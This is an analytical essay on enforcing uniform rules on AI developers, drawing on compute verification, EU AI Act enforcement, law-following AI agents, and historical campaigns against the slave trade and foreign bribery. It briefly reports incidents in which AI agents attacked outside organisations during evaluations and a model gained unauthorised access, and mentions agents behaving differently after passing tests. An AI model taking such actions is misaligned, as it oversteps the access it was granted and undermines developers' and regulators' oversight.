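Training a large AI model releases nothing comparable into the air, but it needs many specialised chips, so most proposals for verifying an agreement start with these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how inspectors could locate the computers used for AI, confirm that known computers are not being used for a large training run, and confirm that a model's reported test results are authentic. Ideally, an agreement would control whether a model is safe, but the science of AI safety is not yet developed enough to write that into a rule, so the paper uses limits on computing power as a substitute.

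Inspectors have to check that what a declaration lists is correct and that it leaves nothing out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear declarations for both. With CFC-11, the air measurements tested completeness directly, since countries declared almost no production and the atmosphere contained more of the gas than that could explain. The nearest equivalent for AI might be to count chips as they leave the few factories that make them and compare the total with what countries declare. That would work better for new chips than for those already sold.

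Correctness is difficult to check because the same chips can train a forbidden model, train a permitted one or answer customers' questions, and an inspector has to learn what they are doing without learning the owner's secrets. A cryptographic proof might let a developer demonstrate something about a computation while keeping the rest hidden. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that earlier work on such proofs exposed the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret.

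There is also less time to detect a violation. A training run may last only months, and it leaves behind a file that its owner can copy, whereas the illegal factories had to keep operating. A five-year delay in detection, like the one for CFC-11, would do far more harm in a fast-moving contest. If breaking the rule let an owner's resources grow 20 percentage points a year faster, they would increase 2.7-fold over five years relative to those of rivals who obeyed.

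### The EU's first use of its powers

The EU AI Act already gives one enforcer legal powers over the largest developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documents from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. The maximum fine for these companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

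The fine rises with turnover, so it doesn't become trivial as a company grows, but it may still be too small to deter violations. The maximum, 3% of annual turnover, is about eleven days of sales. If the AI Office caught one violator in five, the prospect of that fine would deter only violations worth less than about two days of sales. Losing access to the EU market is a heavier threat. A company that makes a fifth of its sales there would lose nearly seven times the maximum fine if it were excluded for a year, though that loss is revenue, not profit.

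The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that some concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. These requests followed the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

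According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the incidents raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking both companies for more details, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed since. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example about computing power.

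This is slow for AI development but not for law enforcement, and it is not yet clear whether the Commission would exclude a leading American model from the market. The Act sets higher penalties where lawmakers were surer of the harm. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

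### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

Fines and inspections target an owner who may already have decided to break the law. Enforcers could also try to keep that owner from finding willing helpers. A scrupulous accountant or lawyer may refuse to take part or tell an inspector, but an intent-aligned AI might do neither.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws themselves. They define agents as systems that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts. The agents would have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that before governments entrust agents with government power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to.

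If this worked, it would deter violators without more inspectors or larger fines. In the example with the £30 million cap, breaking the rule gained a firm £4 million on average. A firm whose agents refused would have to do the forbidden work with people or inferior software, and if that added more than £4 million to its costs, breaking the rule would no longer be profitable. It might also help with treaties. In an earlier series of posts, also called *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe argued that lawless agents undermine agreements meant to keep relations between rivals stable.

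A commenter on the first of those posts, *Law-Following AI 1*, objected that the idea adds little. The commenter argued that an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously good in every circumstance, and that for other laws it may be better to tell the AI directly what people want. O'Keefe replied that he meant compliance with a defined set of rules, not with every law, and that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it. The objection has some force for an AI that serves everyone's preferences, but little for one that serves a single growth maximizer, whose preferences may include breaking the law.

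*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether developers can build agents that reliably obey the law, and whether existing legal categories could accommodate them. An agent might pass its tests and behave differently afterwards. In summer 2026, agents attacked real organisations during evaluations, which their developers had not intended, and this is a reason to take the technical doubts seriously.

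Even an agent that reliably follows the law would not close the gaps described earlier. It could still help the baker relabel his shop as a café or help a company move abroad. It would also need to know whose law to follow when its owner operates in several countries.

The most serious difficulty for competition is that an owner whose law-following agents refuse some orders is at a disadvantage against a rival whose agents will do anything. She bears a values tax again, this time for her choice of software. Governments would have to require that all agents be law-following and catch anyone who used others. That may still be easier than catching every offence, because only a few companies can build the most capable models, and inspectors could test the models instead of watching every firm that uses them. This enforcement advantage shrinks if developers publish the weights of equally capable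 models, since an owner could then retrain a copy in private until it stopped refusing.

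## Two moral rules extended to competitors: the slave trade and foreign bribery

Britain outlawed its own slave trade in 1807, and in 1977 the United States made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Each country then spent decades trying to bind its rivals to the moral limit it had accepted. The two campaigns test the argument for uniform rules because they show what the limit cost, how rivals got around it and what it took to make them obey.

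### What abolition cost Britain

Shortly before Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, British ships carried 52% of the captives taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar, according to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). Defenders of the trade warned that foreigners would take it over. Parliament's first step, in 1806, avoided that problem by stopping British traders from supplying captured French colonies, which Britain would probably return after the war. Supporters could therefore present the measure as a way to weaken France. The full ban could not be presented that way. Abolitionists hoped that other countries would soon follow, but most did not.

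Kaufmann and Pape estimate that abolition and the campaign against other countries' traders cost Britain 1.78% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They reach the figure by adding up eight kinds of loss:

| Source of loss | Share of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
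| Business of shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation paid to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05% |

These figures add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the entry for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the supplies counted in the first row. The article doesn't show how it derived each figure. If the figures count the full value of the lost business, they overstate the loss, because ships and capital could earn something outside the slave trade. Later writers have often repeated the total. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), which disputes much of what modern admirers say about the campaign, gives the cost as 2% of national income without testing it.

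The split between the rows is probably more reliable than the total. Policing foreign traders accounted for less than 3% of the cost, and nearly all the rest came from what Britain itself had given up. Binding rivals cost far less money than the values tax, but about 5,000 British people died in the effort, mostly from disease.

Losing 1.8% of its income every year slowed Britain's growth by only about 0.02 percentage points a year, rather than 1.8, if it would have invested a tenth of the lost income at a return of 10%. For the country as a whole, abolition was therefore close to the one-time cost that an owner can bear without a rule.

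The sugar industry suffered much more. Britain's share of world production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850, so its output grew about 4.3 percentage points a year more slowly than its rivals' output. Abolition did not cause all of this decline, since Cuba and Brazil had more unused land. But British planters could no longer buy captives after 1807 and lost their slaves altogether in 1838, while competitors who used slave labour more than tripled their output over roughly the same period. A country that adopts a costly moral rule can evidently ruin one of its industries while barely slowing its overall economy.

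### Treaties that traders could sail around

Britain had the strongest navy in the world, but in peacetime it had no right to stop foreign merchant ships. A British judge, Sir William Scott, confirmed this in 1817 in the case of *Le Louis*, a French slave ship. He ruled that no government could free Africans by "trampling on the independence of other states". Britain therefore needed a treaty with each country before British officers could search that country's ships.

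By 1826 the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had all agreed in principle to end their slave trades. This put little burden on them, because they did not agree to terms that would have made the promise effective. Portugal allowed searches only north of the equator, so most of the trade to Brazil was not subject to search. France accepted mutual searches in 1831, but British seizures caused such anger there that the two governments suspended the agreement in 1845. The United States refused mutual searches until 1862. A trader whose flag no longer protected him could usually switch to one that did, often the American one.

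Another gap in the early treaties was that they generally let officers seize a ship only if it had captives on board, so a captain could wait off the African coast with an empty hold while a patrol watched him. Britain responded with "equipment clauses", which let officers seize any ship plainly fitted out for the trade, since these preparations were harder to hide than the act itself. Evidence included shackles, or far more water casks and planks than a normal crew could need. Spain accepted such terms in 1835.

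The slave trade shrank at first but did not collapse. Kaufmann and Pape put it at 771,000 people in the 1790s and an average of 525,000 a decade between 1811 and 1850. If Britain's 52% share had disappeared and nobody had replaced it, about 370,000 a decade would have remained. By this rough estimate, other traders replaced about two-fifths of what Britain gave up, though they might have expanded anyway because demand for sugar and coffee was growing.

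SlaveVoyages, a database that historians have compiled from records of individual voyages, shows the same shift by flag. By its estimates, Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried about 1.2 million captives in the first quarter of the century and 1.3 million in the second, while Spanish ships carried about 170,000 in the first and 400,000 in the second.

### Force, sugar duties and the end of the trade

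In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's consent, including ships equipped for the trade but carrying no slaves. Three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. In 1840 a naval captain, Joseph Denman, blockaded a slaving station at Gallinas in West Africa, freed some 800 people and destroyed the buildings that held them. But in 1842 the government's lawyers withdrew their support for such raids. A slave trader sued Denman for his losses. Denman won, but the case took six years and discouraged other officers.

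Even with more patrols, traders faced little risk of capture. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* cites the naval historian Christopher Lloyd's estimate that Britain stopped only about 10% of the traffic. It also quotes the abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton, who said customs officials treated it as an axiom that nobody could suppress an illegal trade with profits above 30%. If a trader made 30% on each voyage that got through and lost everything on the others, a one-in-ten chance of capture would still leave him an average profit of 17%. The navy would have had to catch about 23% of ships to eliminate that profit.

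British shoppers also helped to fund the slave trade while their government was paying for warships to stop it. Britain had long charged higher duties on foreign sugar than on sugar from its own colonies. After emancipation this worked like a tariff against slave labour, and it cost British consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. Parliament then began to equalise the duties because voters wanted cheaper sugar. Sugar production in Cuba and Brazil rose, and by the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 captives a year, nearly as many as at the peak in the 1780s.

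Brazil had made the slave trade illegal in 1831 but had not enforced the law. In 1845 the British Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, and in June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned ships there. Brazil's Council of State decided on 11 July to end the trade, and a new law followed in September. By 1853 the trade to Brazil had virtually stopped.

The British campaign didn't achieve this alone. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that Brazil's government was too weak to enforce such a ban in the 1830s but strong enough by 1850. Many planters had also fallen into debt to the traders, so the two groups no longer had quite the same interests. Only Brazilian officials could keep the trade closed afterwards. But the council met weeks after the raids and feared a war, so British force probably determined the timing.

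Brazil's foreign minister also told the deputies that the rest of the civilised world now opposed the trade. According to *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), decades of treaty-making had produced a growing consensus that slavery was a crime against humanity. The early treaties failed to stop many ships, but they may have made the trade harder to defend in public.

Britain used this kind of force only against weaker countries. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, but backed down when the United States objected. In 1858 it began stopping suspected slave ships in Cuban waters, but withdrew for fear that the Americans would seize Cuba. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1848 after its own revolution, and the United States allowed mutual searches only during its civil war. Cuba, then a Spanish colony, finally enforced a ban on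 slave imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape attribute about 80% of the trade's elimination to direct British efforts and the rest to independent French and American decisions.

Sixty years after the first ban, the rule covered every important rival, but Britain had accepted a stricter limit. Slavery itself remained legal in Cuba until 1886 and in Brazil until 1888. Planters there could no longer import captives, but they could still make the people they already owned work without pay, which British planters had not been able to do since 1838. The common rule therefore removed only part of British planters' disadvantage, and it came too late to restore Britain's share of the sugar market.

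Britain did not press other countries to stop the slave trade mainly to level competition. Kaufmann and Pape reject the theory that it was trying to make rivals share the cost of its morality. By the late 1830s, further cuts in the supply of slaves would mostly have raised the price of sugar for British consumers, and the planters who stood to gain had little influence left. The abolitionists wanted to stop the trade because they thought it a sin for which God would punish the nation.

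Those motives also help explain why Britain persisted. In 1850 the House of Commons voted 232 to 154 against a motion to end the patrols and the treaties, after the prime minister and foreign secretary had threatened to resign. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports research by Gwee and Tan which found that ideology was the main factor explaining support for the patrols. Protestant Dissenters, the core of the movement, made up about a fifth of voters after 1832, and elections were close enough for them to decide which party governed.

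Kaufmann and Pape add that a shared burden might have weakened the policy, because voters would have asked whether Britain was paying more than its share. With Britain acting alone, voters could see the policy as setting an example to the world. This is speculative, but it contradicts the usual assumption that people will accept a costly value more readily if their rivals bear the cost too.

### A law that bound only American companies

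American companies did ask the government to bind their rivals to a ban on foreign bribery. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 followed revelations that American companies had bribed senior officials around the world. It was the first attempt by any country to criminalise bribery outside its borders, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Bribery Beyond Borders* (2025). An American company that obeyed the Act could lose a contract to a French or Japanese rival that bribed legally.

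The best-known evidence that this happened is James Hines's *Forbidden Payment* (1995), which compares American business in countries where bribery was common with American business elsewhere. Four indicators of American business activity fell sharply in the bribe-prone countries after 1977. Hines concluded that the law had weakened American companies without making bribery much less important, as one would expect if rivals took over the deals.

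Others found little or no effect. John Graham reported in 1984 that American exporters had not lost market share in corrupt countries. In 2000 the economist Shang-Jin Wei found that American investors avoided corrupt countries, but not clearly more than investors from other rich countries did.

A large effect is also surprising given how rarely the law was enforced. *The Political Economy of the FCPA* (2017) counts 52 enforcement actions by the end of 2000, or about two a year. With so little risk, a company that cared only about profit had little reason to give up a valuable contract. If Hines is right, much of the loss probably fell on companies that obeyed out of caution or principle.

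Business groups first tried to have the law repealed. When that failed, they pressed the government to extend it to their competitors, and in 1988 Congress told the administration to negotiate with other countries. Members of the OECD signed the Anti-Bribery Convention at the end of 1997, twenty years after the American law. The convention now has 46 members. Each promises to punish its own companies for bribing officials abroad and to let the other members review its record. A country can't block a critical report about itself, because the members adopt reports by consensus minus one.

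For more than a decade, many members did little beyond passing laws. The third phase of reviews, which began in 2010, looked at whether members were enforcing those laws. *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026) counts 259 cases that members enforced between 2005 and 2009 and 641 in the following five years. Because the United States interprets its jurisdiction broadly, it has also prosecuted foreign companies for bribes in third countries. Of the 658 cases between 2000 and 2019 that first came to light outside the briber's home country, American authorities opened 231 in this way.

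Such prosecutions let the United States reach some foreign bribers directly, but they do not seem to have embarrassed other governments into acting. Acorn and Allen tested this in *Transnational Legal Spillover*. Once they accounted for how much a country exports to corrupt markets, American action against one of its companies no longer predicted that the country would start to enforce its own law.

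The evidence on what the convention cost its members is mixed. D'Souza (2009), in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, compared exports to more and less corrupt buyers before and after each member put the convention into effect. Crippa and colleagues cite her work as one of several studies that found members' companies withdrew from corrupt markets. Basarikkasap (2024) found that enforcement can reduce exports, particularly when the analysis leaves out the United States.

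An earlier article by Crippa found that shared anti-bribery rules did not necessarily harm regulated companies that invest abroad. The rules deterred investment in extremely corrupt countries but seemed to help companies in moderately corrupt ones, probably because a company can more easily refuse to pay a bribe when it can credibly say its home government would prosecute it.

### What outsiders did in Vietnam

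The closest look at how companies responded comes from Vietnam, which has many investors from both member countries (mainly Japan and South Korea) and non-members (mainly Taiwan and Singapore). Asking these investors directly about bribery would not work, because the convention gives those from member countries a new reason to lie.

Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, used a survey method that estimates what share of companies paid bribes without identifying which ones did. One random group of companies sees a list of ordinary activities and reports only how many it has carried out. A second group sees the same list with paying a bribe added. If the second group's average is higher by 0.25, about a quarter of its companies paid a bribe.

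About 25% of companies had paid unofficial fees when they registered their business in Vietnam. Before the 2010 reviews, companies from the convention's member countries were slightly more likely to pay than companies from other countries. Afterwards, their rate fell by nearly twenty percentage points. The fall came from companies based in the few member countries that actively prosecuted bribery, while the rate hardly changed among companies from members with weak enforcement. Companies from outside the convention bribed significantly more than before. Jensen and Malesky could not draw a clear conclusion about bribes for government contracts.

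Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *“Leakage” in International Regulatory Regimes*, offered an explanation for the increase. In their model, companies decide whether to try to enter a market honestly and risk failing to get in, or to pay a bribe that guarantees entry. The more companies enter, the less each earns. When a treaty makes bribery riskier for companies from member countries, some of them stay out. The market then becomes more profitable for everyone else, so companies from other countries that had not thought a bribe worth paying now do.

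In a simplified example, a market is worth £12 million, the companies that enter share it equally, and a bribe of £2.8 million is the only way in. Four companies enter, because each earns £3 million, while a fifth would bring each share down to £2.4 million, less than the bribe. If two of the four come from member countries, the treaty adds an expected penalty of £2 million to their costs and they leave. Two companies from non-member countries take their places, since a quarter of the market is still worth more than the bribe. Officials collect as many bribes as before, and the treaty has only changed which companies get the business.

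Chapman and colleagues tested parts of this theory on eight yearly surveys of more than 1,500 foreign investors in Vietnam, from 2010 to 2017. More productive companies bribed less. After 2010, countries that enforced the convention supplied a smaller share of new companies and capital, and non-members and lax members supplied a larger share. Companies from enforcing countries were also more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to Vietnamese businesses, which companies from outside the convention had no need to do. The Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?* reports that bribery rose enough among non-members to offset the fall among members.

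But this doesn't establish that the convention caused the rise. Corruption among foreign investors in Vietnam may have been increasing anyway after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2007, as many observers believed. If so, members' companies would also have bribed more without the convention, and its benefit was larger than the offsetting totals suggest. Chapman and colleagues also had no direct data on how strongly members and outsiders competed, which should matter under their theory.

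Crippa and colleagues tried to fill that gap with recorded bribery cases from 195 countries between 2000 and 2019. They left out cases that the briber's own government uncovered first, because including them would have made the countries that enforce most actively look the most corrupt. They then compared companies from countries that had entered the stricter reviews with all other companies, in markets where the two groups competed a little, moderately or a lot.

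Where competition was weakest, the reviews reduced bribery by about 0.0007 cases a year for each pair of countries, roughly the average level before the reviews. Where competition was strongest, the gap between members' companies and outsiders widened by 0.002. Crippa and colleagues assume that members' companies cut back by 0.0007 everywhere, so they attribute the other 0.0013 to outsiders bribing more. On this estimate, leakage in the most contested markets was nearly twice as large as the reduction by members' companies.

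That assumption may exaggerate leakage. If members' companies used to bribe most where competition was fiercest, they also had more bribery to give up there, so part of the wider gap could come from their bribing less. Still, the pattern fits the complaints of American companies after 1977 and the changes in who invested in Vietnam. The evidence for some leakage is fairly strong, but the amount is uncertain.

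### When the main enforcer stepped back

The campaign against bribery depended on the United States much as the campaign against the slave trade had depended on Britain. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause enforcement of the 1977 law for 180 days, arguing that enforcement had gone too far and put American companies at a disadvantage. The complaint was an old one, but he responded by relaxing the rule at home instead of seeking more even enforcement abroad.

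Under guidelines the department issued that June, prosecutors are to consider, among other things, whether a bribe deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete. A foreign company's bribe is more likely to meet that test than an American company's, so the law could come to burden foreign competitors more than American companies, although its text has not changed.

Other countries did not immediately follow the American example. In March 2025 the British, French and Swiss authorities that prosecute foreign bribery formed a joint task force. Companies in those countries now have to weigh the risk of prosecution at home against the chance that American competitors face a lower risk. China, India and Singapore have never joined the convention, so its members were already competing with large exporters outside it.

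### How far AI owners resemble these competitors

Both campaigns were slow. The last row of the table shows how far an owner would have fallen behind a rival during the delay if they had started level and the owner had grown 2 percentage points a year more slowly.

| | Slave trade | Foreign bribery |
|---|---|---|
| First country bans the practice for its own people | 1807 | 1977 |
| Main rivals agree in principle | 1808–1826 | 1997 |
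| Enforcement starts to constrain main rivals | around 1850 | from 2010 |
| Delay before effective enforcement | 43 years | 33 years |
| Owner's share after the delay | 30% | 34% |

Britain and the United States could wait because their growth didn't depend on the business they had given up. Britain lost most of its share of the sugar market and still became the leading industrial power. An AI owner whose values make its models improve more slowly would have less protection, because slower improvement would affect nearly everything the models do. If a rival grew 20 percentage points a year faster, it would be more than 700 times as large after 33 years.

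The owner with scruples would also need to be powerful. Britain had the largest navy and could threaten Brazil, and the United States could prosecute foreign companies because they wanted access to its markets and banks. A small AI company that refuses to deceive people has no such power over its competitors. Even a strong state might only be able to do as Britain did, binding weaker countries and waiting for equals such as France to change their minds. The relationship between the United States and China is more like Britain's with France than Britain's with Brazil.

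Cheating on a limit on AI would probably be more like bribery than the slave trade, because it would be easier to hide. A slave ship had to cross an ocean with hundreds of people on board, but a bribe can pass through a subcontractor. A developer could keep a forbidden model on its own computers, or pay a company abroad to run one. Inspectors could search for the chips that such a model needs, much as the equipment clauses let navies search for shackles. But AI chips, unlike shackles on a merchant ship, have many innocent uses, so a seizure based on equipment alone would be much harder to justify.

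## Changing the rule, and the power needed to keep it

American law had forbidden foreign bribery for 47 years when President Trump paused enforcement of the ban. A competitor that can persuade a government to stop enforcing a rule doesn't need to hide from inspectors or move abroad to escape it.

For a growth maximizer, this kind of persuasion could be an excellent investment. In the fifty-year example, the rule held it to 8% growth a year when it could have grown at 10%. If it spent a tenth of its capital on a political campaign that ended the rule, after about five years it would be richer than if it had kept the money and obeyed. Even a campaign that cost half its capital would pay for itself in 35 years.

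The human-centered owner gets no such return from defending the rule. Her values hold her to 8% with or without it, so whatever she spends on a campaign makes her poorer. The campaign may still be worth the money to her, because it keeps her rival slow and protects her share, but it adds to her values tax.

### Why small groups with large stakes tend to win

Other people who benefit from a rule could help defend it, but they often don't. Suppose a rule costs three companies £100 million a year each and spares 30 million people £20 of harm a year each. Repeal would cost the public £600 million a year and gain the companies only £300 million. But a campaign that raised the chance of repeal by ten percentage points would be worth £10 million a year to each company. Stopping it would be worth £2 a year to each citizen, who could also leave the work to somebody else.

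The economist George Stigler (1971) based his theory of regulation partly on this imbalance. According to ProMarket (2021), he took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a compact group of producers organises more easily than a mass of consumers. Stigler's best-known claim is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which shapes it mainly for its own benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never uses the phrase.

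Competitors can capture a rule without repealing it. If ten growth maximizers face the same rule, repeal would free all of them, so each would like another to pay for the campaign. An exemption benefits only the competitor that obtains it, while the rule still slows the other nine. Growth maximizers may therefore put more effort into exemptions, like the one American multinationals received from the global minimum tax, than into repeal.

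Later economists have mostly kept Stigler's insight but softened his claim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Sam Peltzman's view that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still hurt competition. American drug makers must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large companies can afford much more easily than small innovators. The bank safety rules of 2010 similarly drove out many smaller banks.

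In ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), a critic puts overclaiming first among five weaknesses in Stigler's article. The critic calls the evidence of political distortion overwhelming but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. This seems right, and it matters here because a rule that an industry has partly shaped may still slow a growth maximizer somewhat.

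Stigler's argument is also weaker when both sides are rich and organised. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* notes that, in his theory, competition between interest groups is the main force behind regulation. In AI, the industry itself has funded both sides.

### The money spent on the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and Public First wants stricter ones. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published soon after the November vote.

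| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, investor Marc Andreessen and others | Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others concerned about AI safety |
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and had no real record on AI. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed election records a week before the vote and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two networks had spent far more on the primaries.

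Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost the primary in June. Leading the Future won, but the fight cost it donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and the group's only named Democratic funder later said he would not give again.

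Campaign spending achieved even less in the general election. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. In Florida it spent over $2 million on the Republican Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but came out in favour of state AI regulation. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

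These results count against the strongest version of the capture theory, but the year was unusual. Stigler's argument depends on the public not paying attention, whereas in the NBC exit poll two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Few rules become an election issue. A growth maximizer could wait until voters lost interest, when the same money would probably achieve more.

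It could also focus on blocking new laws. A US federal law needs majorities in both houses and usually the president's signature, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats won majorities in both houses, but they hold only 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The same obstacles protect a rule once it has become law. The White House accord of September 2026 lacks this protection because it is voluntary, and a company can stop following it. But even a statute needs updating, because a fixed threshold for computing power goes out of date. If opponents block each update, the law will gradually stop covering dangerous models.

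### Attempts to override state AI laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the main rules on AI developers come from the states. The industry and its allies have sought federal preemption, which would override those rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that Republicans were looking for another way to pass a similar measure that November.

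In December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but pressure from the administration may have weakened one in Colorado and helped stop a bill in Utah. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

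In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the senate's leader. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

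Supporters of preemption present it as a call for uniform rules. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, the head of that trade group, argued that conflicting state laws are especially expensive for small businesses and that companies need one national standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This may well be true, but a single standard can be low. If it stops states from requiring more, it treats every developer alike by removing the stricter rules that protected careful ones.

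Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze, and he later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. After the election its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed replacing this bar with a federal minimum standard, so that state laws that protected people better would survive. By the start of December her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and Congress had passed nothing.

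So far the industry has failed to get preemption through Congress, but it has had some success where fewer people decide. For example, Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. After press investigations in the autumn, leaders of both parties in the House supported putting new restrictions into law.

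### When a competitor outgrows its enforcer

A rule that slowed everyone equally would leave shares of resources unchanged, so it would also keep the enforcer ahead of every competitor. The danger is that small failures accumulate. Suppose an enforcer controls 5% of all resources and a growth maximizer 1%. If evasion or a favourable amendment lets the growth maximizer grow 1 percentage point a year faster than the enforcer, it catches up after 161 years. With an advantage of 5 points it catches up after 32 years, and with 20 points after 8.

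The advantage would probably increase along the way, since a larger competitor can spend more on lawyers and politicians. It could also avoid punishment without matching the enforcer's resources, because a government that depends on a company for its military software or a large share of its taxes may already have too much to lose by punishing it. But an enforcer can ask other competitors for help, so a growth maximizer might have to be stronger than all of them together before it could openly ignore the rule.

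Adopting the rule early makes such an alliance easier. Suppose human-centered owners hold 90% of all resources, growth maximizers hold 10%, and there is no rule. If the growth maximizers grow 2 percentage points a year faster, the human-centered owners' share falls to 77% after fifty years, and they lose their majority after 110. After that, they can bind their rivals only if the rivals consent.

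If opponents have a 2% chance each year of repealing an early rule, it has only a 36% chance of lasting fifty years. But a majority that notices the repeal can pass the rule again, and a five-year lapse with a 2-point gap would lower the human-centered owners' share only from 90% to 89%. So the greatest advantage of acting early is that the majority can restore the rule each time it is repealed.

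The drawback of legislating early is that this is when lawmakers know least about what to forbid, and voters may not yet see the danger. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and suggests that another catastrophe could build support for a stronger world order.

### A single highest authority

Bostrom calls a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level a singleton. Among other powers, the agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control major features of its territory, including taxes. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

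A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom also counts a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment, provided that enough people follow it for outsiders to gain by joining. This would work like a climate club that had grown to include everyone. A singleton might enforce only a few background rules and leave its inhabitants to pursue very different aims.

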